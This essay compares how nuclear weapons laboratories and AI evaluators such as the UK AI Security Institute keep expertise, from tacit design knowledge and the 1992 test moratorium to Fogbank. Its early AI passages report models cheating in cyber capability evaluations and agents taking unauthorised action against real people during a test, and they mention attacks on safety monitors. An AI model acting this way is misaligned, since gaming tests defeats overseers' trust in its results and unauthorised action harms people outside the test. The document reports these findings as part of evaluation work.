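# Nuclear Custodians and AI Overseers: Keeping Expertise When the Technology Stands Still and When It Moves

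## What nuclear custodians and AI overseers each have to know

Governments rely on small groups of experts to keep nuclear weapons safe and, in the past few years, to find out how dangerous new artificial intelligence (AI) systems are. These experts and the institutions that employ them are custodians, responsible for keeping a dangerous technology under safe control over a long period. The two technologies change at very different speeds. A US warhead may be decades old, and the people who look after it study how it ages. The most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier AI, are replaced within months. Few writers have directly asked whether expertise can last for generations under both conditions, and the question remains open.

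A weapons scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico has to judge, without setting one off, whether a Cold War warhead would still explode as its designers intended. The last US nuclear test, code-named Divider, took place on 23 September 1992, according to Spivey (2022), in *Divider, 30 years later*. The directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command must still send the President and Congress an annual assessment of the stockpile, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) explains. To contribute to it, the scientist needs to know the physics of the design, the records of the old tests, and what thirty or forty years do to plutonium and explosives. The warheads change slowly, because parts age and replacement parts sometimes contain different materials. Bob Webster, deputy director for weapons at Los Alamos,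 says in Spivey's article that such changes make the physical models of a weapon's components more and more complex.

An evaluator at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, may have to judge a model that is a few weeks old. In some tests, evaluators build an imitation company network, called a cyber range, and see whether a model can break into it. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two models from the US company OpenAI, one of them only a month old, took over its hardest range without human help in every completed run. The evaluators had not planted a way in. They had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do rather than what an ordinary user could get them to do. An earlier OpenAI model had failed every attempt.

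Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". The institute built Zero Energy after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get through an easier range, in April 2026. Models reached the top of Zero Energy within eight months of that first success.

Such an evaluator must know more than how to build ranges. The AI Security Institute has shown that raising the cap on how much computing a model may use during a test changes how capable the model appears, so the evaluator has to set a sensible cap. In July 2026 it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so the evaluator also has to read the record of a run and tell a real solution from a fake one. During another, supposedly routine, cyber test, AI agents took sustained action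 against real people and organisations without authorisation, so the evaluator must also know how to contain the agents being tested.

Weapons scientists can no longer observe the nuclear explosions they have to predict. AI evaluators can run a model as often as their budget allows, but they may need a different test for the next model.

### Who the custodians are

The best-known nuclear custodians are the US weapons laboratories. Los Alamos and Livermore design the weapons, and Sandia does the supporting engineering. Regulators such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian power plants, are also custodians, as are the officials who oversee the cleanup of contaminated land, including the Nevada site where the United States carried out 928 of its nuclear tests. The cleanup officials' subject changes the most slowly, since the contamination will outlast anyone's career.

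Government institutes, outside evaluators and the companies' own safety staff oversee AI. The British institute, founded in 2023, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and companies give it access to leading models before release. In 2026 it and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested the cyber abilities of the model Kimi K3. Private firms also evaluate models, and one of them, Irregular, worked with the British institute on cyber tests. The companies' safety staff run monitors that track what AI systems do, and the British institute attacks those monitors to find their weak points.

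Nuclear custodians and AI overseers are only loosely comparable. Los Alamos looks after the weapons it has to vouch for, while the British institute depends on others for access to the models it tests. The work the institute describes is testing, research and advice to governments, and does not include licensing. It is more like a nuclear regulator than a weapons laboratory, but it lacks a regulator's power to refuse approval. The people who both hold frontier AI and judge its safety are company employees. Lessons from Los Alamos about keeping experts may therefore fit them better than they fit government evaluators, although AI companies are very different employers from Los Alamos.

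### Knowledge on paper and knowledge in people

In a chapter on nuclear weapons in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi distinguish explicit knowledge from tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy, such as data, drawings and computer code. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that nobody has fully written down, and perhaps nobody could. People acquire it by practice, usually beside someone who already has it. For example, a child can't learn to ride a bicycle from a manual. Parents know how to ride but can't put into words how they do it, so they run alongside while the child practices.

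The distinction matters to custodians because explicit and tacit knowledge are lost in different ways. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that explicit knowledge survives if enough people hold copies, short of a social catastrophe. Tacit knowledge decays when people stop practising it, and it can die out if no new generation learns it. Later generations may recover it, as some archaeologists believe they have recovered the Stone Age skill of shaping flint. But without complete instructions, recovering a skill may be as hard as discovering it was, and people may never be sure that they have recovered the original skill rather than invented a new one that does a similar job.

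Both jobs require explicit and tacit knowledge. Warhead designers have explicit knowledge in drawings and measurements from old tests, but their sense of which small discrepancies are worth worrying about is largely tacit, as MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews with nearly fifty current and former laboratory staff suggest. AI evaluators' explicit knowledge includes Inspect, a testing framework that the British institute releases as open-source software, but a sense of when a model is performing below its ability is harder to publish.

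MacKenzie and Spinardi worry about losing skills that would still be useful. AI evaluators could keep a skill after their job stops requiring it. This can happen at any moving frontier, meaning a field in which what an expert must know changes substantially within a few years.

Several figures suggest that AI evaluation is such a field. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts more than 30 frontier systems studied in two years. When Claude Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026, the institute remarked that two years earlier the best models could barely manage beginner-level cyber tasks, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026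 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. The revision raised the implied growth in a year from a little under threefold to nearly sixfold. Two models released that spring then exceeded even the faster trend.

All of these numbers measure models, however, while the definition concerns experts. A model can become six times better at a task while the method of testing it stays much the same, so capability curves cannot show how much of an evaluator's knowledge becomes outdated.

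### What the 1992 moratorium stopped

Nuclear weapons designers once ran far more experiments than they do now. Between 1945 and 1992 the United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests by its own count, an average of more than twenty a year. The moratorium that ended nuclear explosive testing began as a short pause. Senators Mark Hatfield, Jim Exon and George Mitchell attached it to a spending bill, and the Senate adopted their amendment by 68 votes to 26 in August 1992. According to the League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban*, the amendment called for nine months without tests, then a little over three years with up to fifteen tests of the safety and reliability of existing weapons, and an end to underground testing after September 1996.

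President George H. W. Bush signed the bill reluctantly. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who did fieldwork among the Livermore scientists, explains in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* that Bush signed because the bill also paid for a particle accelerator in Texas, a state he believed he needed in that year's election. In a statement from NNSA (2022), Jill Hruby, then head of the agency, which is responsible for the weapons laboratories, recalled that few people thought the pause would last when Bush signed. The next test, Icecap, was nearly ready to fire in Nevada, and its tower was still standing thirty years later.

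The fifteen permitted tests never took place. Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's energy secretary, worried that they would lead back to permanent testing. At a meeting she held in May 1993, the laboratory directors argued for more tests and three physicists argued for a ban. Gusterson interviewed ten of the people there, who all agreed that it went badly for the directors. Clinton extended the moratorium, and the laboratories turned to stockpile stewardship, the programme that maintains the weapons through simulation, non-nuclear experiments and inspection.

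The moratorium stopped explosive tests, but the warheads stayed in service and the laboratories stayed open. Scientists could still do subcritical experiments, which stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, and had done 34 of them by May 2024. The United States also kept the option of testing. Its policy is to be able to conduct a test within 24 to 36 months of a presidential order, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the laboratories stay ready partly by exercising their workforce.

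The three-decade US halt to nuclear testing has a weak legal basis. Under the 1992 law, the ban lifts if a foreign state tests after September 1996, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have all done so. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would prohibit all nuclear explosions. Since then the halt has depended on each president choosing to continue it. Donald Trump suggested in October and November 2025 that the United States could start testing again, without making clear what would change. In September 2026 Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) ("A treaty untested by time") still described the moratorium as in doubt. The laboratories have therefore had to keep people who can manage without tests, while the government also wanted people who could resume them.

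### The nuclear analogy and its critics

People who work on AI policy often draw on nuclear history. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent before the US Senate in 2023, and he has also suggested a Nuclear Regulatory Commission for AI. The most complete survey of such comparisons in research is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works that explicitly use the nuclear domain to discuss AI governance, and reviewed 43 of them. She sorts them into four problem areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation.

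Writers who discuss an atomic agency for AI commonly warn that AI will develop faster than any institution can respond, and that inspectors would find fast-changing software harder to monitor than nuclear material. Hatz also worries that the most relevant nuclear parallel may shift faster than scholars can publish on it.

None of the four areas is about keeping a skilled workforce. The closest discussion is under domestic regulation, where some authors want deep technical expertise inside the regulator but don't explain how a public body would retain it. The gap may be partly due to Hatz's method, because she included only works whose main subject is AI. This excludes the sociology of weapons design, which has the most to offer on how experts learn.

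Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), would drop the analogy altogether for three reasons. First, AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas nuclear technology matters in world politics mainly because of the bomb. Second, no input to AI is as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest, but people smuggle them, and better algorithms get more out of existing chips. Third, a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even a crude, old one changes its position in the world, whereas AI becomes more valuable as its performance improves.

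They make a strong case against trying to stop AI's spread with the methods used to control nuclear weapons, but only their third reason bears closely on retaining experts. If old warheads keep their strategic value, knowledge of them stays valuable too, whereas some of what evaluators learned about an old AI model may lose value if the model matters less once a better one exists.

Critics of the comparison disagree about whether pace separates the two technologies. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, also think the differences between nuclear weapons and AI outweigh the similarities, but they list rapid evolution as a similarity. That fits the early nuclear decades, but it does not describe the American stockpile well, which has gone without a nuclear test since 1992.

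Hatz answers critics that a comparison can teach something even where the cases diverge. If a policy worked for nuclear technology but would fail for AI, finding out why is useful. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich similarly argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that history offers lessons but not blueprints. She also warns against oversimplifying the nuclear case. For instance, the supposedly hard line between peaceful and dangerous uses of the atom emerged from long political and technical negotiation, and most proliferation crises centered on where it lay.

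On Hatz's reasoning, the difference in pace is a good reason to compare nuclear custodians with AI overseers. Does advancing technology make expertise harder to keep, or does it mainly change which expertise is worth keeping? If governments enforced a halt to developing more capable AI, would the difference disappear and put AI overseers in the position the weapons laboratories have been in since 1992?

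## How weapons designers learn, and what they lose when testing stops

What the weapons laboratories stood to lose when testing stopped in 1992 depends on what their designers knew and how they had learned it. The fullest account is MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), a chapter of *Knowing Machines* that began as a 1995 article. The two sociologists argue that documents and software were never enough to design a weapon, and that a few dozen people supplied the rest from experience.

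### Codes, tests and judgment

Designers predict how a weapon will behave with large computer programs, which they call codes. A typical American code of the early 1990s had between 100,000 and a million lines. The underlying physics was well established, but applying it to a particular weapon was hard. One designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people couldn't even write down all the relevant equations, much less solve them. The codes therefore had to approximate some things and leave others out. By one interviewee's estimate, they accounted for 95% of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half.

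Nuclear tests corrected the approximations. Theory could not supply some of the numbers a code needed, so designers estimated them from test measurements and adjusted the code to fit. They used a new code only after it reproduced the results of earlier tests. Even then, they thought a prediction "pretty good" if the energy of the explosion came within 25% of it. Nobody could explain why some modern designs fell well short of their predicted energy, or why a code sometimes gave the right answer.

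When a model correctly predicts the result of a nuclear test, designers may not know why, and the test reveals too little to tell them. The explosion ends almost at once and destroys any instrument close to it, so most of the data measure only the combined effect of everything that happened. Several models can fit the same data. One designer explained that each might look fine in one set of circumstances and be completely wrong in another, and that designers would not know which circumstances those were. Between 10% and 30% of US tests investigated the physics instead of trying out a weapon, but they had the same limits.

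Designers used judgment to make up for the shortcomings of codes and tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi use "judgment" to mean an experienced designer's feel for what will work, which parts of a code to trust, and how much an ageing component or a manufacturing quirk matters.

Much of this judgment went into small decisions. Components got nicked and scratched at the factories, and discarding or fully testing every damaged one would have cost too much. The factories sent reports to the laboratories, where designers decided which scratches mattered. In the late 1980s Livermore was handling 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system. Factory workers had tacit knowledge too, because written specifications always left something out and people on the production line learned how to fill the gaps. For one process, engineers tried several instruments for checking that a metal surface was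 clean, and found none as good as the human eye.

It is hard to preserve a weapon by building it again. Batches of material differ, suppliers go out of business, new safety rules forbid old ingredients, and different people do the work. Two weapons made from the same drawings are never quite identical, so somebody has to judge whether the differences matter.

### Learning beside a senior designer

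This judgment took years to acquire. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees said that even a recruit with a background in the relevant physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Younger designers took their simulations and their interpretations of experimental results to senior designers with test experience. Colleagues reviewed every design intensively before it went into production, and the reviews could be rough. A Livermore designer told Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the test schedule, and that he had seen men in tears over how colleagues received their proposals.

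One designer tried to write all this knowledge down in a classified textbook of weapons design, but failed because the subject was "too dynamic". MacKenzie and Spinardi take the failure as a sign that the knowledge is hard to put into words. But "dynamic" could also mean that the subject kept changing. In that case the textbook should have become easier to write once designers stopped testing, which would not have helped if the problem was that the knowledge was tacit.

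Few people had this knowledge. One interviewee thought the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another counted about forty at Livermore and thirty at Los Alamos, and called them the only people who understood nuclear explosions. The estimates may differ because the interviewees had different standards for who counted. Both are tiny compared with the workforce of Los Alamos alone, which reached roughly 15,600 in the early 1990s.

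In *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), the anthropologist Laura McNamara, who spent six years at Los Alamos from 1997, describes the testing programme as a place of learning. A test could take several years to prepare, and a complicated one could cost tens of millions of dollars and involve hundreds of people, from physicists and machinists to miners and crane operators. McNamara doubts that any one person ever understood everything about such a test. Newcomers joined one group of specialists and took on more responsibility as they did more of the work. They could keep practising because another test was always on the way.

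Tests also showed which designers were good. In his essay for the Institute for Advanced Study, Gusterson writes that tests regulated the laboratory's social hierarchy, and that "people were tested as much as weapons". A senior Los Alamos designer, whom McNamara calls Robert, said that lawyers have a bar exam and doctors have medical boards, but weapons designers had never set up an equivalent because nuclear tests did that job. He wanted to know who would certify the experts now that testing had stopped, and who would certify their replacements.

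The moratorium therefore ended the work through which newcomers had learned and the trials that senior designers had used to decide whom to trust, as well as the supply of test data.

### Uninvention, deliberate and accidental

People often say that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. MacKenzie and Spinardi disagree, because the tacit part of the craft might vanish if nobody designed or made weapons for perhaps two generations. The delay in reinventing it could be useful. If a government also had to produce the nuclear material afresh, intelligence agencies might detect the effort before it succeeded. The two sociologists put the idea to a wider public in a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

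Lasting disarmament would take more than the loss of skills. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex. Governments would also have to dismantle its materials and institutions and change how people think about the weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi likewise call for control over nuclear materials and for governments to stop seeing a need for the bomb.

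Custodians have more to fear from what MacKenzie and Spinardi call accidental uninvention, in which a country keeps its weapons but gradually loses the people who have seen one tested. A designer who joined a laboratory at 27 and finished ten years of training just as testing ended would turn 71 in 2026. The designers who remain must still decide whether changes in ageing warheads matter.

In 1993 Los Alamos gathered 22 leading current and retired staff to discuss its future, and several worried that designers' judgment would deteriorate. One found it scary that there would be "no shortage of people" willing to certify weapons nobody had tested. On this view, a laboratory that loses its tacit knowledge may still fill its posts easily, but its new experts may not realise what they lack.

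### New teams with old blueprints

Interviews show what designers believe about their own knowledge, so MacKenzie and Spinardi check those beliefs against the history of new weapons programmes. If documents were enough, a new team with good documents should have found the job fairly easy.

The first team expected building a bomb to be easy. The physicist Eugene Wigner reportedly told Edward Teller that putting one together would be obvious once they had enough plutonium. The first plan for Los Alamos, in 1942, provided for 43 people, including five secretaries, but less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The physicists had most of the nuclear theory they needed by early 1943, and practical engineering problems took up much of the time after that.

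Livermore opened in September 1952 with access to Los Alamos's diagrams and data, but only a small minority of its staff had designed weapons before. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed. The first explosion was so weak that it left the tower that held the device standing, and Livermore staff tried and failed to pull the tower down with a jeep before their rivals from Los Alamos could photograph it. In April 1954 Livermore's first hydrogen bomb test produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. The laboratory did not have a successful test until March 1955.

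Livermore's record is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the laboratory deliberately chose not to copy Los Alamos and some of its trouble came from trying something new. But relations between the two laboratories were also bad enough to make it difficult to work together in person, which is the kind of contact MacKenzie and Spinardi say tacit knowledge requires.

The Soviet team set out to copy the first American bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos and spied for the Soviet Union, had supplied a detailed diagram and description of it. The team received his material in the second half of 1945 and tested its own bomb in 1949, so the work took slightly longer than the original American project. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, said that his colleagues still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. When he first asked for 70 people, officials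 questioned why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number.

More than twenty scientists from the British mission had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them helped write a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American work. The British bomb project still took five years. Early plans called for a research establishment of fewer than 400 people to handle both reactors and weapons, but by the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons. The scientists knew what the finished bomb should look like but often didn't know how to make its parts, because none of them had worked on everything at Los Alamos. They also changed the design they had meant to copy.

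Later programmes had similar trouble. US officials said that China gave Pakistan a proven design, and that Pakistani scientists still needed several years to master it. Iraq bought foreign equipment and obtained weapons-related software, but had not built a bomb by 1991. Its greatest weakness was a lack of skilled people, though an Israeli air raid had also made its reactor useless in 1981.

### How strong the evidence is

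These timescales do not show how much a lack of tacit knowledge delayed the programmes. All of them except Livermore had to produce their own nuclear material as well as design a weapon, and producing the material is usually the larger job. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nobody knows how long the design work would have taken on its own. Livermore could draw on the national stock of material, but it chose to try new designs, which makes its failures hard to interpret.

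The first Soviet, British, French and Chinese tests all seem to have succeeded, although only the British team had extensive personal contact with people who had built a bomb before. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this is awkward for their argument, and answer that the teams had to recreate the knowledge themselves, with large staffs and years of experiments. Even so, a capable state can evidently start without the tacit knowledge and acquire enough of it to build a first bomb that works. Knowing that the task is possible also helps, and engineers can learn some of the relevant skills in civilian nuclear power. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the transition faster than the Americans had.

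Simple weapons may need less judgment than advanced ones. Cold War pressure for smaller and lighter warheads pushed American designers towards what some of them called "the cliff", where small changes can greatly affect performance. Everyone involved agrees that such designs need experienced judgment, but the need is more disputable for bigger, cruder weapons. In the Nth Country Experiment, recounted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons background to produce a credible design from unclassified sources. The experiment covered only design, though, and most of the trouble in the national programmes came from manufacturing.

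The point about simple weapons counts mainly against the idea that nuclear weapons could be deliberately uninvented, since a state that had forgotten how to build an advanced warhead might still manage a crude one. It is much less reassuring for the custodians of the American stockpile, whose warheads tolerate less error.

The designers also had reasons to exaggerate. Some of the testimony came from a campaign against a test ban, and designers whose jobs were at risk stood to benefit from seeming irreplaceable. According to Gusterson, Livermore's main product was nuclear tests, so a test ban would hurt it more than any other arms control measure. MacKenzie and Spinardi looked for people with different interests and found that the minority of laboratory staff who supported a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered. The computer specialists also did not claim that their codes were enough,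 although they might have gained from saying so.

Ray Kidder, a veteran designer and the only public dissenter at Livermore, may be the best witness on this point. He told Congress that the country could keep its weapons reliable without tests. He proposed rebuilding weapons as they aged and relying on the judgment of experienced designers. Kidder and the laboratory's management disagreed about the need for tests, but both relied on that judgment.

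A larger gap in the evidence is that all these programmes were starting out. Their history shows that people who have never built a bomb find it hard to learn how from documents, but not what happens to people who have the skill and stop using it. Apart from some memories of the pause in testing between 1958 and 1961, the claim that the knowledge decays rests mostly on general reasoning about tacit skills and on the designers' own fears. Finding out required observing a laboratory that had stopped testing.

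### The laboratories after the last test

McNamara did so, responding directly to MacKenzie and Spinardi. By 2006 the United States had gone nearly fifteen years without a test, and many of its most experienced designers had left. Yet nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the deterrent, and the weapons programmes seemed remarkably healthy. She concludes that weapons work was both more stable and more contested than MacKenzie and Spinardi had imagined.

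She explains this by treating knowledge as something a community produces by working on shared problems, not as a stock that shrinks as people retire. She is therefore pessimistic about archives. Everyone involved in a nuclear test understood the purpose of a memo written for it, but much of that context disappeared once the test was over. "This is all in my head," said one retiree she watched annotating data from a 1980s test. He was adding the notes because many things could affect the data's quality, and someone without test experience might not know to allow for them.

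But if shared work creates knowledge, new work can create it too. McNamara met a young physicist who had joined Los Alamos after his doctorate and worked closely with two of its most respected senior designers. They told him stories about the testing era and the role of intuition in writing codes. "I'm learning the lore," he said. Senior designers had feared that the younger generation thought weapons research was passé, but he did not seem to.

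The renewal was uneven. The physicists who built instruments for underground tests had once belonged to some of the most powerful groups at Los Alamos, but recruitment of such physicists fell steeply after 1992. By 2000 the average age of technical staff in their division was 49, and most of one group's members had retired within four years. Designers could still teach newcomers because they still had warheads to assess, but the instrument builders had far less of their old work to pass on.

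Gusterson also thinks apprenticeship survived. Stockpile stewardship gave Livermore new ways to train people and to establish whose judgment counted most. He is less sure of the value of the result. He notes that within a decade Livermore went from insisting that tests were essential to saying they were not, and built agreement among its staff around the reversal. On his last visit, the designers told him they had great confidence in the weapons, partly because they agreed so well with one another. He kept thinking of a senior designer who told him in 1995 that an inexperienced designer with a code is like a drunk driver, wrongly sure of his judgment.

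That comparison shows the weak point in McNamara's case. She shows that the community survived and that outsiders still trusted it, but neither fact establishes whether its judgment is still good. The designers would be confident and would mostly agree if the old skill had survived, but they might be just as confident if it had not. A nuclear test would help distinguish these possibilities, but the moratorium rules it out. McNamara was also something of an insider, since her paper came from Sandia, one of the three laboratories.

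### Stopping late

The Americans stopped testing at a favourable moment for keeping what they knew. Weapons design had required virtuoso innovation in the early years, but by the 1980s it was fairly routine. Some of MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees found it bureaucratic, unchallenging or even "dull". The number of good designers had peaked well before the moratorium. Designers still did not understand everything, as the unexplained test results show. But they had decades of results to work from, and colleagues who had seen many tests and could teach for years.

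An earlier halt would have left much less to preserve. If testing had stopped in February 1955, more than two years after Livermore opened, the lab's senior staff could have taught newcomers about several failures but would have had no successful test of their own to compare them with. A halt to frontier AI might likewise come before its overseers have settled on methods worth handing down.

Several of Gusterson's interviewees at Livermore called stockpile stewardship boring, according to McNamara, but most of the designers McNamara met at Los Alamos did not. Ending the tests may have made the work duller for some people, but others were bored with designing weapons before testing ended.

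## How nuclear expertise has been kept since 1992, and how fixed the technology is

Congress set up stockpile stewardship to maintain the warheads, but the programme has also become the main way to train weapons scientists and give them a reason to stay.

George Miller was responsible for more than a dozen nuclear tests at Livermore, then helped develop stewardship and became the laboratory's director in 2006. In March 1992 he told a congressional panel that the country wasn't ready for much tighter limits on testing, partly because it had not found a way to stop expertise and judgment from eroding. In *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, a reply to Mark Schneider's call for testing to resume, Miller (2025) concludes that the warheads do not currently need tests. His change of mind gives his conclusion some weight, although he is defending a programme he helped build.

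### What the scientists practise on

Much of a designer's work now is comparing simulations with the results of old nuclear tests. Before 1992, designers often had to adjust their codes differently for each test, even when the designs were closely related. Miller writes that computers have since become ten million times more powerful. Designers can now check a code against all the tests in a broad category of warheads at once, often without significant adjustment. This standard is harder to meet because a change that improves the fit with one test can worsen the fit with another. No single approach yet reproduces the whole American test record.

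The old tests also left puzzles. From the 1960s on, Livermore's codes seemed to show nuclear tests violating conservation of energy. Physicists eventually solved the problem with better theory, simulations and experiments. Problems like this give someone who has never seen a test a reason to study the old tests closely.

However, reproducing an old result is easier than predicting a new one. Designers in the 1980s had to commit to a prediction before the explosion, whereas a designer who checks a code against a test from 1983 already knows the result.

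Non-nuclear experiments restore some of the risk of being proved wrong. In a hydrodynamic test, explosives crush a mock-up made with a substitute for plutonium while X-ray machines record what happens inside. Subcritical experiments use real plutonium. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) argues that scientists need experiments on many components together, because the components can interact in unforeseen ways. Miller also values the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser at Livermore, as a place where scientists learn to question their assumptions.

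A subcritical experiment involves many of the same trades as an underground nuclear test. Los Alamos National Laboratory says hundreds of scientists, engineers and technicians work on each one, along with miners, electricians and pipefitters in Nevada. These experiments preserve some of the apprenticeship that McNamara described, but the laboratories have averaged only about one a year since 1992, a small fraction of the old rate of nuclear testing.

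Other experiments can be just as slow. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes a hydrodynamic test that took its staff eight years, starting in 2017. In September 2025 the laboratory used its proton beam to film plutonium in motion for the first time since 2007, so a physicist who joined in 2008 could have worked there for seventeen years without seeing it done.

The annual assessment of the stockpile gives designers regular practice in defending their judgment. The team responsible for each weapon presents its evaluation to the laboratory directors. A team from the other design laboratory independently assesses the same weapon, as do internal "red teams" whose job is to find fault. A separate panel examines the data for US Strategic Command. Miller says every step he saw was extremely intense.

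Schneider, whom Miller quotes, thinks that the process has become "a quasi-political exercise" and that the laboratories have developed vested interests. Miller was one of the directors, so his testimony cannot settle the matter. But he usefully points out that the United States never carried out enough tests to measure a warhead's reliability statistically, so certification always depended on expert judgment.

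Engineers and production workers get much of their practice from refurbishing warheads. The Stockpile Life Extension Program, which began in 1996, replaces ageing parts so a weapon can serve another 20 to 30 years. The laboratories design the changes, the factories make the parts, and workers take apart some of the first finished weapons to check them.

Refurbishing warheads keeps a narrower set of skills alive than designing them did. Miller says the refurbished warheads are no more new than a restored 1980s Chevrolet, and that the skills needed for major modifications have atrophied. In 1974 he took over a design group at Livermore after a new design had failed to perform as expected. The group then developed, built and tested a completely different design in about four months. He blames today's slower pace on weak factories and poor organisation rather than the lack of tests.

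### Teaching people who have never seen a test

Better computers don't seem to have shortened the apprenticeship. Leslie Sherrill, a Los Alamos physicist, says it takes 5 to 10 years to become truly productive in weapons design physics. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees gave almost the same figures in the last years of testing. Los Alamos now runs a three-year course for 10 to 15 students at a time. They spend up to 20 hours a week on it alongside their jobs.

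The laboratory also tries to preserve what older staff know. Over eight years it has recorded more than 100 videos of experts, many of them close to retirement, explaining their work and decisions. An AI-based search tool lets researchers query more than two million documents. Ron Cosimi, a retired test director, thinks some of this effort came too late. He says that in the testing years knowledge "went from one brain to another, and now a lot of it is gone."

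Few of the people who taught by word of mouth can still be working. Thomas D'Agostino, who headed the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) until January 2013, put the number of nuclear scientists with testing experience in the "mid- to low teens". He presumably meant only the designers, not everyone who had worked on a test. Brannen, in *Nuke Expert Pool Shrinking*, expected every scientist who had designed and tested weapons to leave the government within about five years, which means by 2018 at the latest.

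The last people to join before the moratorium had little time to learn. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes an astrophysicist, Guzik, who arrived as a doctoral student in 1987, served an apprenticeship in nuclear testing and joined the staff in 1989. She belonged to the last generation to work on tests and had been there for only five years when they stopped in 1992. If full training takes ten years, the youngest people with test experience were only halfway through it. Their students have had to learn about tests second-hand.

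Stewardship costs far more than teaching. According to Miller, the NNSA's budget for research, testing and engineering is $3.28 billion a year. In 1985 the government spent $548 million on nuclear tests, or about $1.65 billion in today's money. The modern budget covers a wide range of research, while the 1985 figure covers only the tests, so the two figures don't show that stewardship costs twice as much as testing. Neither figure includes warhead refurbishment.

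### Fogbank

In 2000 the NNSA began refurbishing the W76, a warhead carried on submarines. The refurbishment required a material called Fogbank, whose composition and purpose are secret. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee had made Fogbank in the 1980s but could no longer make it. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives three reasons: the plant had kept few records of the process, almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained of the production facilities.

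The NNSA recognised the danger and planned to build a new facility early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, experiment in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. But the facility, Y-12's first new manufacturing facility in 30 years, opened about a year late. The contractor had underestimated the work needed to start it up, and argued with the NNSA about which safety rules applied. Work in the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when the NNSA moved the money to other warheads, and later resumed on a smaller scale than planned.

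Officials also dropped the substitute at first, because Y-12 had made Fogbank before and they were confident it could do so again. The agency's own review of an earlier refurbishment had warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. Better reasons were that the Navy wanted a material with a record in nuclear tests, and that the computer models of the time could not show that a substitute would behave exactly like Fogbank.

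In March 2007 the NNSA found problems with the final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished W76 was ready in September 2008, a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went to solving the production problems and $23 million to developing a substitute after all. The other $24 million kept the Pantex assembly plant in Texas on standby, which included maintaining the skills of technicians who had no refurbished warheads to assemble.

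Los Alamos later explained the faulty batches in *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), an article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. The original purification process had left an impurity that subtly changed the material's structure. A later stage of production depended on this change, but nobody had documented, tested or controlled it. The new process removed more of the impurity, which made the Fogbank worse. Once engineers understood this, they worked out how much of the impurity the material needed, added it in a separate step and monitored it.

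The old records had missed something that the original workers apparently did not know either, so interviewing them before they retired might not have helped. As long as Y-12 kept the old purification process, it got the right impurity without anyone needing to understand why. Fogbank is an imperfect example of lost tacit knowledge, since a person with a tacit skill can at least do the job. Keeping the plant running would have protected the process more reliably than keeping the staff.

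In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe for Fogbank. The agency said it had closed one plant and had to build another, and that retirements had made this harder. It may well have kept a written recipe, but following it did not at first produce usable Fogbank.

The NNSA's suggestion that forgetting was only part of the cause is better supported. GAO found that the delay in starting the new facility almost exactly matched the delay to the first warhead. If the facility had opened on time, engineers would have had twice as long to find the problem, so the $69 million was due to poor management as well as lost knowledge.

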